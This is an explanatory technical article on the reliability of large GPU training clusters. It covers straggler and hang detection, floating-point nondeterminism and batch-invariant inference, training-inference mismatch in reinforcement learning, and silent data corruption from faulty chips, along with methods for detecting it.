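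To find stragglers, SCOUT replays one layer between training steps, with the same input and random numbers on every peer. Suppose four peers take 99, 100, 101 and 140 milliseconds. Their median is 100.5 milliseconds and the median distance from it is 1 millisecond, so the slow peer is 39.5 times that distance from the median. Using the mean and standard deviation would make the slow peer much less obvious, because it raises the mean to 110 milliseconds and the standard deviation to about 20, which puts it only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

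The source of slow communication is harder to locate because the delay affects the whole group. SCOUT looks for a machine that belongs to several slow groups. If ranks 4 and 5 are slow when they communicate, and so are ranks 4 and 12, the machine hosting rank 4 is the likely cause.

Replaying *V* inputs through one of a model's *N* layers every *I* steps takes about *V*/(*IN*) of the training time. For three inputs, 50 layers and a replay every 20 steps, this is 0.3%. Wang estimates this fraction but does not measure SCOUT's effect on training speed.

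Wang tested SCOUT on 16 A100 GPUs in two servers, using a tiny three-layer model. SCOUT identified the slow rank in all three straggler tests and passed all 120 main tests of hangs and delayed input. But the stragglers were easy to spot because they were 250 milliseconds late on a replay that normally took less than 1.6 milliseconds. Wang injected every fault in software and acknowledges that SCOUT's accuracy, false alarms and diagnosis time have not been measured at production scale.

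SCOUT also cannot find faults that all peers share. If every GPU slows down equally, none is an outlier, and if most peers have the same fault, SCOUT will flag the healthy ones. It would also miss the overloaded last stage that Lin and colleagues often found, because it compares ranks only within a stage.

Engineers have to compare a cluster with its own past performance to notice a shared slowdown. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, describes a firmware update that lowered the power limit of every AI chip. Each component passed its tests, but a standard training benchmark took 5% longer per step, so the team held back the update. The firmware engineers had expected the slowdown but had not told the people responsible for the benchmark.

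### Removing a group of suspects

Finding the exact cause of a fault takes time and may leave thousands of GPUs idle, so ByteRobust gives priority to isolating the fault quickly. If network traffic stays at zero for ten minutes, it collects a stack trace from every training process. A stack trace lists the functions that a process is in the middle of running. ByteRobust sorts the traces into sets that match and treats the largest sets as healthy. It then looks for the parallel group that the remaining machines have in common and removes every machine in that group.

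In one example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 were waiting to combine gradients, while machines 12 to 15 had stopped at three different points in the backward pass. All four stopped machines belonged to the same pipeline, and ByteRobust removed them without establishing which had stalled first. When a job is slow rather than stuck, ByteRobust compares traces five times at ten-second intervals and removes the group with the most outliers overall.

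During one real hang, ByteRobust removed six machines and the job resumed on replacements. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

Removing a pipeline group from a job on 9,600 GPUs deliberately takes out about eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than 90 minutes tracing a hang by hand, and a 90-minute delay on 9,600 GPUs wastes 14,400 GPU-hours. Seven healthy machines have 56 GPUs, which could sit in testing for more than ten days before losing as many GPU-hours. In a job on 128 GPUs, they would match the loss from a 90-minute delay in about three and a half hours, so a careful search for the faulty machine makes more sense there.

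ByteRobust does not often need this method. In two large production jobs, it handled 199 of 300 incidents by running automatic checks, removing machines and restarting, and 24 by using stack traces to choose a whole group to remove. Removing machines does not fix a software bug, because the replacements run the same code. If failures continue after a restart, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the code, which resolved another 26 incidents.

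A successful restart does not prove that the removed group of machines was at fault, because a brief network problem might have cleared up in the meantime. Engineers still have to test the removed machines to establish the cause, and an intermittent fault may not reappear during those tests.

### False alarms and misplaced blame

On a large cluster, even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one of 1,200 machines is faulty, and a check always catches it but also flags 0.5% of healthy machines. On average, it will flag six healthy machines along with the faulty one. Requiring two alarms in a row would almost eliminate the false ones if the errors were independent. ByteRobust does this for switches, so it takes 60 seconds instead of 30 to detect a dead switch.

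Repeating a flawed check doesn't help. In one case at ByteDance, a diagnostic tool slowed training by removing a lock on the GPUs' clock speed.

Timing can also suggest the wrong cause. Vashishtha was six days into a firmware rollout when it stopped automatically because too many servers in one zone had failed to reboot cleanly. Those servers had already been stuck for hours on a known hardware fault, but the update looked like the cause because the reboot exposed the fault. The team changed the check to ignore servers that had been unhealthy before the update, and finished the rollout nine days later.

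With this fix, the check can no longer detect when an update makes an already unhealthy server worse. The fix also depends on a reliable record of each server's health before the update. ByteRobust reduces the confusion by installing new training code on the machines a job already uses. If the job then fails, engineers can rule out a newly assigned machine as the cause.

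## When two correct computations disagree

An operator can find a slow GPU by timing it against others that do the same work. But if two GPUs get different results from the same calculation, that doesn't prove that either one calculates wrongly. Two healthy GPUs can get different results from identical inputs, and a single server can answer the same question differently an hour later, usually because the same numbers were added in a different order.

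### Why the order of addition matters

Much of the arithmetic in language models uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Eight digits are enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 the format can hold only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties chooses the neighbor whose last binary digit is 0, which is 256. So

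(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Both calculations round every step correctly. Adding the small numbers first happens to give the exact answer here, but no simple rule gives it for every sum.

GPUs usually add up the products in a matrix multiplication in a 32-bit format and then round the result to bfloat16. This reduces the differences but does not remove them, because the 32-bit format has the same problem from 16,777,216 upwards. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in random orders and got 102 different results.

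### What changes the order

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and most operations have several kernels that can do them. To add 1,000 products, one kernel might use a single core. Another might give 250 products to each of four cores and then add the four subtotals, which is faster if those cores would otherwise be idle. The two kernels group the additions differently, so they can round differently.

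Serving software often picks the kernel by the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. A large batch keeps every core busy without splitting any sums, but a small one does not. The same request can therefore go through different arithmetic depending on how busy the service is. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the other requests in a batch and found that their number could change a result, but their content never did.

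Parallel layout can affect the result when it splits a sum. Under tensor parallelism, four GPUs produce four subtotals for the all-reduce to add, and eight GPUs produce eight. Pipeline parallelism doesn't split sums, and when Cankaya used it to run a model on one, two and four GPUs, the results were identical.

Different types of chip also add numbers in different orders and approximate functions such as square roots differently. The matrix circuits of Nvidia's A100 add eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations use other groupings that software cannot change. Cankaya got the same bits from two A100 cards at different cloud companies. Software updates can have a larger effect than changing the card. A major update to Nvidia's libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1–5%.

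### Determinism, batch invariance and reproducibility

*Run-to-run determinism* means that the same program, given exactly the same inputs on the same machine, always produces the same bits. A GPU program can lack this property if it uses atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. This is a common explanation for why a language model's answers vary, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. Cankaya found them only in certain kernels for integer-quantized weights. Training is more likely to be affected, because a common method for the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, uses them.

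*Batch invariance* means that the answer to a request does not depend on which other requests share its batch. A server can be deterministic without it. Such a server would give the same answers again if all its users sent the same requests at the same times, but no single user can arrange that.

*Reproducibility across hardware* goes further and requires the same bits from another type of chip or another parallel layout. A batch-invariant server does not automatically provide this, since each chip can follow its own fixed order of operations.

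### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always picked the most probable token rather than sampling at random, but the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can swap their order, and every later token is then computed from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are affected most, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

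The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels divide a sum in the same way whatever the batch size. For example, they split 1,000 entries of an attention sum into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, even if more cores are free. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The improved version's throughput was therefore 38% lower than the ordinary software's. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%, but that figure applies to matrix multiplication alone.

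Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the slowdown from these modes on two models running on four H100 GPUs. The typical time per output token rose to between 1.59 and 6.34 times normal in SGLang, and to between 2.83 and 10.3 times in vLLM. Some of the highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they overstate the slowdown at a manageable load. One user's need for determinism can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests whose throughput fell by 56% when one of them needed a deterministic answer.

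Several newer methods try to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a fixed order and redoes any that differ. *MarginGate* (2026) saves work by rechecking only tokens that nearly tied with another candidate. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes so that batch size doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but results can still differ when a change in the batch causes a switch from one kernel to another. Detent, which Xin and colleagues built, finds the few settings through which the batch affects the choice of kernel and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. The typical time per token was then 1.01–1.22 times normal. However, fixed settings suit only the traffic they were chosen for. With settings tuned for short chats, one test on long documents took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings,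 and the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels the feature as beta. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for both training and serving, with what the company calls minimal overhead.

Most users would notice little benefit from bitwise reproducibility. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using the ordinary software. The wording of the model's response changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. However, 790 mismatches on a healthy server would make a bit-by-bit check of the computation useless.

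### Sampling with one engine, training with another

Small numerical differences can seriously harm reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training makes the tokens in the good ones more probable. Most systems generate the answers with a serving engine, which is much faster at this than a training engine, and compute the gradients with the training engine. Both engines load the same weights, but their kernels differ. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the training engine therefore learns from samples generated by a slightly different model, while the standard method assumes they came from the model being trained.

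Suppose the serving engine writes a token to which it gives probability *q* = 0.475, and the training engine gives the same token *p* = 0.500. Their ratio is

*k* = *p*/*q* = 0.500/0.475 = 1.053.

The serving engine generates this token about 5% less often than the training engine would, so the training engine can compensate with importance sampling, which multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient by 1.053.

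Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why some tokens need a much larger correction than others. They measure the disagreement in odds, and write *ε* for the difference between the logarithms of the two engines' odds, so that *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^*ε* × *q*/(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives

*k* = *p* + (1 − *p*)e^*ε*.

In the example, *ε* is 0.1. The same *ε* gives a ratio of 1.001 for a token with *p* = 0.99 and 1.104 for one with *p* = 0.01. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of *ε* hardly depends on how confident the model is, so the ratio is furthest from 1 on improbable tokens. Extreme values are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

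Reinforcement learning can fail for many reasons, so it is hard to attribute any one failure to rounding. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of rounding with VeXact, a serving engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. The study trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after 280 steps, and its score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. In a smaller model, the ordinary engines disagreed only slightly on average, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by about 1, a probability ratio of 2.7 or 0.37. The study tested mainly mathematics tasks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in other kinds of training.

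Multiplying by the exact ratio can let one token with a huge ratio dominate an update, so Yao and colleagues cap the ratio. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 2.7 is multiplied by only 2. This adds a small systematic error but makes the updates much steadier. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident. In their tests on three mixture-of-experts models, it gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared.

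Which correction works also depends on where the mismatch comes from. To save time, many systems let the serving engine keep old weights while the training engine updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to old weights grows. They tested score centering, which subtracts the mismatch's average effect on the weight updates. With centering, the trained model scored 46.5% when the serving engine used 8-bit weights, as high as with no mismatch, but only 12.2% when the serving engine kept its original weights for all 40 steps. Adding importance sampling raised the 12.2% to 32.0%. These were short runs on a model with 0.6 billion weights, so the exact scores may not carry over to larger models.

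Other remedies reduce the disagreement itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of bfloat16's eight but covers a narrower range of values. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records which subnetworks the serving engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones.

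Making the two computations match bit for bit removes the numerical part of their disagreement. Xin and colleagues ran their trainer on Detent's kernels, using a training recipe that fails on the ordinary setup. The ordinary run's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500. The Detent run stayed stable and reached 0.843, but took 18% more time per token.

### Exact comparison or a tolerance

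Anyone who checks one computation against another has to decide how much difference to accept. An exact comparison flags even a single differing bit. It works only if both computations add numbers in the same order, but then it can expose even a tiny fault in a chip or a small unreported change to the program. It still misses mistakes that both computations share, such as a bug in their common code.

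Alternatively, the checker can accept two results *a* and *b* if |*a* − *b*| ≤ *τ*, where the tolerance *τ* is large enough to cover the differences between healthy machines. In the bfloat16 example, *τ* has to be at least 2, because 256 and 258 are both legitimate results. But a defective chip that flips the last stored bit of 256 also produces 258, and the checker would accept it.

The tolerance a checker needs depends on how much they know about the provider's hardware and software. In Cankaya's tests, number format and quantization caused the largest differences, followed by the attention method and the type of chip. Batch size and tensor-parallel layout mattered less. A checker who knows the chip and the software can therefore use a fairly narrow tolerance and has a good chance of detecting quantized weights. If the provider can claim to have used any chip and any attention method, the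 checker needs a wider tolerance and may miss a modest change to the model.

Cankaya describes how a dishonest operator can also cause differences deliberately, by hiding messages in the choice of tokens or adding unreported work to a batch, and then blame rounding. Statistical checks can limit how much an operator hides this way but cannot rule it out. Averages can also hide problems when the operator is honest. In one of the VeXact study's comparison runs, two standard measures of how far the model's probabilities had moved looked normal for about 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

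Cankaya argues that an operator can keep the faster kernels and still allow exact comparison by recording the batch size, one extra number for each forward pass, along with the hardware and software versions. A checker can then repeat the additions in the original order. To demonstrate this, Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts the exact bits that several types of Nvidia GPU produce, including those from a full forward pass of a model with four billion weights.

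On a busy server, recording the batch size may not be enough to reproduce a result exactly. Xin and colleagues found that results also depend on how much of a prompt the server had already stored from earlier requests, and on how the scheduler divided the rest. An operator who wants exact checks without batch-invariant kernels would probably have to record those details too, and an incomplete record could make a correct computation look faulty.

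## How faulty chips corrupt a model without warning

When two chips of the same type run the same program on the same inputs with a fixed order of addition, any difference in their results means that one of them has calculated wrongly. Often there is no other sign of the error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). The term describes an outcome rather than a type of defect, because the same defect can leave one calculation unharmed, crash another and silently corrupt a third. A faulty chip used for inference corrupts individual answers, but one used for training can leave lasting errors in the model's weights.

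### Transient, permanent and intermittent faults

A transient fault happens once and leaves the chip undamaged, as when a particle from a cosmic ray flips a bit. Repeating the calculation gives the right answer. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect, such as a wire in an adder that always carries a 1. The adder still often gives the right answer, because the defect has no effect when the wire should carry a 1.

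An intermittent fault comes and goes. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, describe how a degraded transistor or connection can delay a signal slightly, so that it arrives too late only at certain voltages or clock speeds. The damage is permanent but the wrong results are not, so repeating a calculation on the same chip may or may not expose it. (Meta uses "transient" differently, for faults such as crashes under heavy load that are hard to reproduce.)

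Permanent and intermittent faults come from manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak parts that fail early, and wear. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), the rate of defective chips that pass factory tests and reach datacenters is at least ten times what published industry targets allow.

### Why error-correcting memory does not help

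Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each value and compares them with the value when a program reads it back. If a bit has flipped in the meantime, the two no longer match. But an arithmetic unit produces a new value that has no check bits yet. If a defective unit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the memory computes check bits for 5, so the wrong answer passes the check when a program reads it back.

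Repeating every multiplication on a second unit can expose such errors, but it doubles the computation. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a datacenter GPU whose caches and memory had error correction. The faults still caused about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, nearly as many as the 28,000 cases in which the chip hung or reported an error.

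### The missing files at Facebook

Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent corruption in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a database that kept losing files. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size, and for some files it got zero and wrote nothing. The logs of the machine responsible showed no errors. The engineers eventually traced the fault to core 59 of one CPU. Rounded down to a whole number, 1.1⁵³ is 156, but this core returned 0 every time, even though it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly.

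Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines then found hundreds of defective CPUs. The same year, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported similar defects at Google in *Cores that don't count*. They called the affected cores "mercurial" and noted that a small change to a program could make its results much more or less reliable, because it could change which instructions ran and whether they used the defective part.

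### How common it is

Meta now puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from cosmic rays, but does not say over what period. Two other figures count events during training instead of defective chips. Google estimated that silent corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two, and Meta attributed six of the interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption.

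Six interruptions in 54 days is one every nine days, which is close to Google's estimate, but the comparison means little unless we know how many chips Google used. Llama 3 trained on 16,384 GPUs, so the rate was one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At a defect rate of one in a thousand, about 16 of those GPUs would have been defective. If each had stopped the job once a day, Meta would have recorded 864 interruptions.

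The figures can still be consistent, because a defective chip may rarely make a mistake. Core 59 gave wrong results only for certain inputs, and other defects appear only at particular temperatures and voltages or after months of use. Screening may also have removed some of the bad GPUs before the run.

More importantly, the six interruptions include only corruption that someone noticed, and an error that changes a gradient slightly does not stop the job. The web notes *Silent data corruption* point out that Google does not explain exactly how it detects corruption, or whether it catches every event or only errors in the high-order bits, which change a number most. A few detected events may be misattributed, since engineers often infer corruption when a problem disappears after they repeat the calculation, and some software bugs disappear the same way. Apart from such mistakes, the reported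 counts are a lower bound.

Counts of defective chips are incomplete too. Meta (2022) found that short tests run alongside normal work caught 70% of its fleet's known corruption within 15 days. Only longer tests on machines taken out of service could find the other 30%.

### Fifteen faulty nodes

These figures don't measure how corruption affects a model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 15 nodes that a cloud platform had rejected for SDC. Some had been healthy when they entered service and began failing tests after use in training. The researchers paired each rejected node with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy nodes gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

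In the first comparison, the researchers compared the two nodes' outputs after each attention or feed-forward block, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the correct ones so that no error could reach the next block. Three nodes produced no errors in this test. On the worst node, an average of 2.89% of the values from the forward pass of attention were wrong. Errors came in bursts between long stretches of correct output. On four nodes, the average wrong value in the worst forward-pass results was off by more than 100 times the correct value.

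In the second comparison, both nodes calculated the full gradient for each training step of a model with about eight billion weights. Before the next step, the researchers copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node. They measured the noise as the size of the difference between the faulty gradient *g*′ and the correct gradient *g*, divided by the size of the correct gradient, or ‖*g*′ − *g*‖/‖*g*‖. The noise never exceeded 5.1%, and on 10 of the 15 nodes it stayed below 1.5%.

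Finally, they let each pair train for 2,500 steps without corrections. The two nodes' losses stayed nearly identical, but their weights moved steadily apart. One node matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps and then quickly diverged.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty nodes were about as accurate as those trained on the healthy node, but they often gave different answers. Ma and colleagues write that this disagreement was no larger than the effect of shuffling the training data differently. Excluding two failed runs, this is true for five of the six tasks. The exception is ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where reshuffling changed 14.6% of the answers and training on one faulty node changed 21.5%.

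Both failures were on Node 6. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on several nodes, and most recovered. Node 6's spike came near the end of training, and its model got every test question wrong, while the healthy node's model scored 90.8%. Node 6 also scored zero on RACE, another reading task.

| Node | Highest average share of wrong values | Worst gradient noise | Fine-tuning on six tasks |
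|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None found | 0.2% | Same answers as the healthy node |
| 6 | About 2 in a billion | 0.4% | Zero accuracy on two tasks |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% | Different answers, similar accuracy |
| 11 | 2.89% | 5.1% | Different answers, similar accuracy |

The amount of corruption poorly predicted the damage to the models. Node 11 had by far the most errors and still produced good models, while Node 6 had almost none in the first test and ruined two models.

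### How small errors cause lasting drift

Gradient noise of a few percent can push the weights steadily apart, because in ordinary training the faulty node calculates its next gradient from weights that are already slightly wrong. The second comparison removed the accumulated difference after every step, so it measured only new errors.

Let *d* be the difference between the two nodes' weights along one direction, and *h* the curvature of the loss in that direction, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The two gradients then differ by about *hd* because the weights differ, plus any new error *e* from the hardware. With the simplest optimizer and step size *η*, the difference after the next step is

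*d*_next = (1 − *ηh*)*d* − *ηe*.

If *ηh* is between 0 and 2, the old difference shrinks. If *h* is zero, the difference stays forever, and the loss curve doesn't show it because the loss is flat in that direction. If *h* is negative or *ηh* exceeds 2, the difference grows even if the chip never makes another error. For instance, if the factor 1 − *ηh* is 1.01, a difference of one millionth grows to about 0.02 in 1,000 steps.

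This fits the third comparison, in which most of the faulty nodes drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the hardware error only starts the drift and that the shape of the loss surface determines its speed. They did not measure that shape, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Drift alone does not mean a worse model. A healthy run that adds its numbers in a different order can drift for the same reason. Ma and colleagues also say that the models converged to different optima, but their evidence does not establish this because they stopped after 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000.

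### Thousands of runs with simulated faults

With 15 nodes, it is hard to separate the effects of a fault's location, frequency and timing. Tyagi and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, injected faults instead. They simulated defects in the circuit design of the H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong values. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 16 real H100s while software imposed these patterns on one GPU's results. They used only faults that the chip's own error detection would have missed. Each run had a fixed error rate, the chance that the fault would occur at a given step.

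They completed 7,664 runs with models of 124 million and 355 million weights. To judge the results, they used perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which was 28.54 without faults. Depending on model and number format, 57–76% of the runs finished within 1% of that value, about the normal variation between healthy runs. The results for the smaller model were:

| Number format | Within 1% of normal | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
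|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank 8-bit training as the most resilient because its finished models varied least in perplexity, but it crashed most often. Float16 training crashed least often but more often produced a damaged model. An operator might reasonably prefer a crash, because it shows that something is wrong.

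Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity, but damage appeared at rates of 5% and above. Even with a fault at every step, the median float16 run ended at a perplexity of 28.58, almost the normal value, but the worst 5% of those runs ended at 192 or higher.

In some runs, the loss spiked occasionally and recovered, because the training software skips a step when the loss is not a valid number. When faults were more frequent, the software skipped so many steps that training stalled and the loss rose. In other runs, every number remained valid but the loss settled above normal. Failures were hardest to notice when the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. Models from these runs had nearly normal perplexity but scored lower than healthy models on two language tests.

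Early faults did more harm than late ones, but the part of the calculation they affected mattered even more. Errors in a GPU's final weight gradients did little damage, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute partly to averaging with the other GPUs' gradients. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients passed back between layers, were much more harmful. Averaging can't fully explain the difference, because the GPUs also average the gradients that these errors end up in. A more likely reason is that these errors spread through other layers first and reach many more weights.

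### Real faults and injected ones

*TrainSDC* (2026), which proposes a defense against corruption, separates studies of faulty production hardware from studies that inject errors deliberately. With real faulty nodes, researchers don't have to guess how a defect behaves. But the 15 nodes were selected using the cloud platform's tests, so the sample contains no defects that those tests miss. Measuring the nodes also changed how they behaved. Node 14 rarely made mistakes when the researchers compared results after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They suspect that frequent pauses reduced the load on the chips. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty node, whereas a large job would average that node's gradients with those of many healthy nodes.

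Fault injection lets researchers repeat a fault exactly and change one condition at a time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) did this with intermittent faults on a single GPU. The results depend on how realistic the faults are, and many injection tools flip one bit at random. In Tung and colleagues' circuit simulations, about half of the corrupted values became zero and only 1% became infinite or invalid. Of the other values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one flipped, compared with 72–98% in reports on CPUs. One fault often corrupted several values in a regular pattern.

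These simulations are also artificial in some ways. They ran short test programs whose output memory started filled with zeros, so a fault that prevented a write left a zero where a real training job might have left an old value. *LLM-PRISM* shares six authors with this study but gives single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones. It also chose its own mix of error rates, so the 57–76% of runs that finished normally is not the probability that a job with a real defective GPU would turn out well.

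Both studies found that weights can drift while the loss looks normal. Their results on rare faults seem to conflict. Such faults had no measurable effect on perplexity in Tyagi and colleagues' runs, but Node 6 ruined two models with very few wrong values. The comparison is loose because one study counted affected steps, the other counted affected values, and their models were very different sizes. Ma and colleagues attribute the spikes to the loss surface of each task. Testing that would require recording Node 6's errors and replaying them in other fine-tuning runs, but the researchers had only temporary access to the faulty nodes before the platform repaired them and returned them to service.

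## Detecting silent data corruption during training

An operator can notice a wrong result only by comparing it with something, such as a stored correct answer, a second run of the same calculation, a checksum, or the normal behavior of the training run. The choice of comparison matters most for permanent faults. Suppose a defective GPU returns 40 instead of 32 every time it multiplies 4 by 8. If the operator repeats the multiplication on the same GPU, the answer is 40 again and the check passes.

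### Tests with known answers

Operators test GPUs before adding them to a cluster and often retest them later. They take a machine out of service, run a set of calculations, and compare the results with stored answers from a healthy chip. This exposes a GPU that miscalculates 4 × 8, for example, if the test includes that multiplication.

Real faults can be very hard to trigger. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same small training job 50 times on a ByteDance GPU that had already corrupted data, and only one run went wrong. The errors also appeared only when the numbers were in certain ranges. The team then ran the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines with known faults, and the tests detected two. ByteDance had earlier reported a detection rate of about 70% for such tests, but strict screening before these eight machines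 entered service had already removed the easier cases.

A test also cannot detect faults that appear after it ends. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked when faults first appeared in ByteDance's GPUs. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of these faults. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment and 40% after about a year. One GPU in Lei and colleagues' study failed a memory test, passed every test after a reboot, and failed again a month later.

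### Running every operation twice

In duplication, the GPU performs each operation twice and compares the results. This doubles the arithmetic but requires no stored answers, so it can check operations on the real training data.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of detecting corruption by using computation that training already repeats. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Because activations take up a lot of memory, many training programs discard most of them and recompute them when needed. SpareTrain compares the recomputed activations with the originals.

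SpareTrain repeats most other operations while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs. The GPU has to keep each operation's inputs until it repeats the operation, so memory limits how many repeats it can postpone. In one example, five operations are waiting to be repeated, but memory has room for the inputs of only three. SpareTrain repeats the two shortest immediately and saves the other three for idle periods.

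In tests on up to 32 H200 GPUs, training took 3–14% longer than without protection, and throughput was 12–35% higher than with simple duplication. These figures imply that simple duplication made the jobs at most about 1.6 times as long. It didn't double their length because it doesn't double the time GPUs spend communicating and waiting.

Park and colleagues call SpareTrain's detection complete. That may be true for the operations it covers, but it can still miss some faults. SpareTrain repeats the work on the same GPU, so the defective multiplier returns 40 both times and the results match. It would catch the fault only if the second run happened to use a different, healthy circuit on the chip.

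### Checksums on matrix products

In 1984, Huang and Abraham published a way to check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Take

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The last entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 18 + 32 = 50. The defective GPU calculates 18 + 40 = 58 instead.

To check the result, the program adds up the columns of the first matrix, which gives (4, 6), and the rows of the second, which gives (11, 15). It then multiplies these sums by the original matrices to predict the row and column sums of the product. The second row should add up to 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, and the second column to 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

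| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Predicted sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of row 2 and column 2 are both 8 too high, so the error is in the entry where they cross. Subtracting 8 from 58 restores the correct value, 50. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the extra multiplications increase the work by a fraction of about 2/*n*, or 0.05% for *n* = 4,096, though moving the extra data also takes time.

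This method can catch a permanent fault even when the same chip runs the check, because the predicted sums come from different multiplications, none of which is 4 × 8 in the example above. However, a defect that doubled every product would double both the actual and predicted sums and go unnoticed. Errors can also cancel in a plain sum. Freivalds' check, a related method, makes this unlikely by using random weights in the sum.

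The example uses whole numbers, so correct sums match exactly. In training, the GPU rounds each result, usually to bfloat16, so the sums differ slightly even when nothing is corrupted. Take a row of 4,096 results between 1 and 2. In this range, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so rounding typically shifts each result by about 0.002 and the sum of the row by about 0.14. To avoid constant false alarms, the checker might allow a difference of 0.58, about four times the typical shift in the sum. It would still raise a false alarm for about one row in 16,000, and it would miss an error that changed a result from 1.25 to 1.75.

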